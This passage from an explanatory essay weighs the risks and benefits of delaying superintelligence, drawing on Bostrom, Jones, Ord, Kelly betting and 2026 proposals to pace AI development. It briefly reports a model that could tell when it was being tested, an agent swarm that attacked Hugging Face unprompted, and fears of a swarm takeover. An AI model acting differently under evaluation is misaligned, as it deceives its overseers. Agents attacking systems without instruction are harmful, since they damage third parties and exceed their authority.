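| Humanity's survival, at Ord's estimate of the risk from everything except AI | 0.07% | About 32 years | 0.7% |

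The first two rows differ because of a simplifying assumption. If people face a constant risk of death and have an average of 40 years left, 2.5 percent of them die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. The 11-year figure is somewhat too high, because people alive today will die at higher rates as they age. Still, even someone who counts only existing people may have good reason to wait years rather than months.

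The last row shows what happens when future generations count. An old person who dies during the delay loses their chance of a very long life, but humanity continues. Bostrom leaves this perspective for later work. His defenders can reply that governments seldom give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and that it is hard to tell a dying patient to wait for the sake of those people. Binder found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers should accept even higher risks. This is a reason to worry about who decides, because an elderly billionaire has more to gain from haste than a child does.

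The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launches superintelligence chooses for everyone, including people who would never take the risk. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, so giving extra weight to those who are worst off would favour launching sooner. But people might not agree to a launch that would benefit them, and many also care about things that a count of life years leaves out, such as whether their grandchildren will have a world to live in.

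Waiting could also teach people how dangerous a system is. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest when researchers can study the finished system, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing before wide release. When he adds tests to his model, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average delay by almost two years and lowers the risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. But the tests have to be informative. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could detect about half the time that researchers were testing it, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of safety.

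### Repeated gambles

Even favourable gambles can ruin someone who keeps taking them. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and a bet on heads pays even money, a gambler who stakes everything on each toss multiplies their expected wealth by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 each time, so maximising expected wealth always means betting again. After ten tosses, expected wealth is 6.2 times the starting sum. That average comes entirely from the 0.6 percent chance that all ten tosses land heads, which would make the gambler 1,024 times as rich. The gambler has a 99.4 percent chance of being broke by then.

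The Kelly criterion is a rule for avoiding this. For an even-money bet, the gambler should stake a fraction of their wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 60 − 40 = 20 percent. Their wealth then grows by about 2 percent per toss in the long run, and they never lose everything in a losing streak.

Civilisation can treat most technologies this way. If a new drug or power station design fails badly, people can withdraw it and try something else. But humanity can't stake only a fifth of its survival on a technology that might kill everyone. If each such technology has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving 70 of them is about 50 percent. The risk could accumulate in the same way over successive generations of AI. Twenty generations with a 1 percent risk each would give an 18 percent chance of disaster.

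Taken literally, the Kelly criterion rules out any bet that could lose everything, because it maximises the average logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Jones's planner also uses a logarithm but accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, because in his model death counts as zero welfare, which is a large but finite loss. So even with a logarithm, people still have to decide how bad extinction is.

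Refusing every risk would also be too strict, because humanity faces other dangers whether or not it builds powerful AI. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. If it eliminated the risk from everything other than AI, which Ord puts at nearly 7 percent per century, accepting a single 5 percent risk to build it would lower the total risk over a hundred years. This holds only if the danger from AI ends after the launch, rather than recurring with each new system.

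### How fast, and under what safeguards

Society has options between unrestricted AI development and no AI at all. Rodriguez points out that governments could stop companies tomorrow from building more powerful AI, and people could keep using today's chatbots. She thinks today's models could still transform science and medicine. If she is right, a slowdown would preserve many of AI's benefits.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers train, test and guard their systems, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster. The models of Jones and Bostrom suggest how valuable such choices could be. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 420 units, as at the start of this section, safeguards that cut the risk from 10 to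 5 percent are worth 21 units. That is as much as a 21-percentage-point increase in the chance of an extremely good outcome instead of a neutral one.

In the summer of 2026, many people in the AI industry began to say publicly that it was moving too fast. In an open letter, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describe the letter in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* and break its argument into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be seriously risky, and being able to slow it down is a good way to reduce the risk. Someone can agree with the request without being sure of the first claim, because the employees asked for the ability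 to slow down, not an immediate halt.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for slower progress now, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Since researchers can learn more from today's models, he thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

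His plan starts with independent evaluators who work inside each company, followed by limits that companies in democratic countries agree on, and then an attempt at a global agreement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that in November he added a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic also postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei runs a company that competes in this race and went public that same month, so his motives are open to question. But a delay also hurts Anthropic, and his argument about what researchers can learn from current models doesn't depend on his motives.

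Some critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that Anthropic's standards are anywhere near good enough for superintelligence.

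### The costs of slowing down

Delaying AI can lead to deaths that it would have prevented. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Roughly 62 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths in a given year, but a year's delay meant it prevented none, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many people now alive as would die because of it.

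The actual number of deaths caused by delay is probably much smaller. LEAP's experts expect about 1.15 million fewer deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria by 2050 if progress is rapid instead of slow. A delay that caused that many deaths would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.014 percentage points. Including other diseases would raise the death toll, but even if it were ten times as high, the required reduction would be about 0.14 points. The lives lost to delay are therefore a strong argument against waiting for decades or slowing down without using the time, but a fairly weak one against a one-year delay spent on effective safety work.

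Competition is the harder problem, and it already discourages companies from taking time over tests. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Countries face the same pressure. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. That suspicion is understandable, since Amodei supports limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes.

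Whether a developer should slow down alone depends on how likely a rival is to overtake it. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading developer is careful and carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, which slowing down would cut to 3 percent. If a careless rival overtakes it, the risk is 15 percent. With a 10 percent chance of being overtaken, slowing down lowers the total risk to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.2 percent. With a 30 percent chance, it raises the risk to 6.6 percent. Slowing down reduces the risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 17 percent. So it makes sense for a developer with a long lead to slow down alone, but one with a short lead needs an agreement with its rivals and a way to check that they are keeping it.

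A badly designed pause could also do harm even without a rival. If it stopped safety research along with the rest of AI development, people would wait longer for AI's benefits and gain little from the delay. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include safety progress during a pause. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found cases in which some pause is best. But he assumed how much safety progress a pause would produce, and a real pause might produce less.

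Amodei's case for slowing down modestly seems stronger than the case against it, provided developers use the time for safety work and the leaders slow down together. It is much less clear that a country should stop completely while others continue.

### What underdelivery changes

Jones points out that AI is most likely to threaten people's existence in the same futures in which it makes them much richer. If AI falls short of expectations, both the benefits and the risks therefore tend to shrink. If weak AI adds 0.4 percentage points to growth and two years to people's lives, Jones's formula with γ at 2 gives a largest acceptable risk of about 1.7 percent, compared with about 8 percent for the stronger AI described earlier. LEAP's forecast for an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 falls by a similar proportion, from 10 to 2 percent. On these rough figures, weak AI is about as good a gamble as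 powerful AI, though less is at stake.

If AI falls short of expectations, whether its benefits or its risks shrink more depends on the cause. If progress stalls because researchers reach a technical limit, the danger of losing control of AI falls sharply and there is less reason to slow development, but we would still need rules against fraud and surveillance.

Slow adoption has nearly the opposite effect. Hospitals and companies may take decades to make good use of AI while laboratories continue to build more capable systems. The benefits then shrink or come later, but the danger from the best models remains. This strengthens the case for caution, because the public would lose few near-term benefits if the laboratories slowed down.

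A crash in AI shares could make AI safer or more dangerous. Companies with less money train fewer large models, which slows the race without any treaty. But they also cut safety research, and may release a product too early in an attempt to stay in business. A government might also drop planned rules to help the struggling industry, just when those rules would slow growth the least.

If AI disappoints because governments or developers held it back, that doesn't show that AI had little to offer. To judge whether the restraint was worth the lost benefits, people would have to ask what it prevented and what researchers learned in the meantime.

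Because nobody knows yet which of these will happen, there is a case for rules that apply only when they are needed. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a rule would impose almost no burden if AI stalled below the thresholds, and it would already be in place if progress sped up again. Fist and Khan similarly argue for preparing now with policies that would do little harm if the risks turn out to be exaggerated. A fixed ban on large training runs would be harder to justify if AI underdelivers, because it would keep blocking useful systems after the reason for it had gone.
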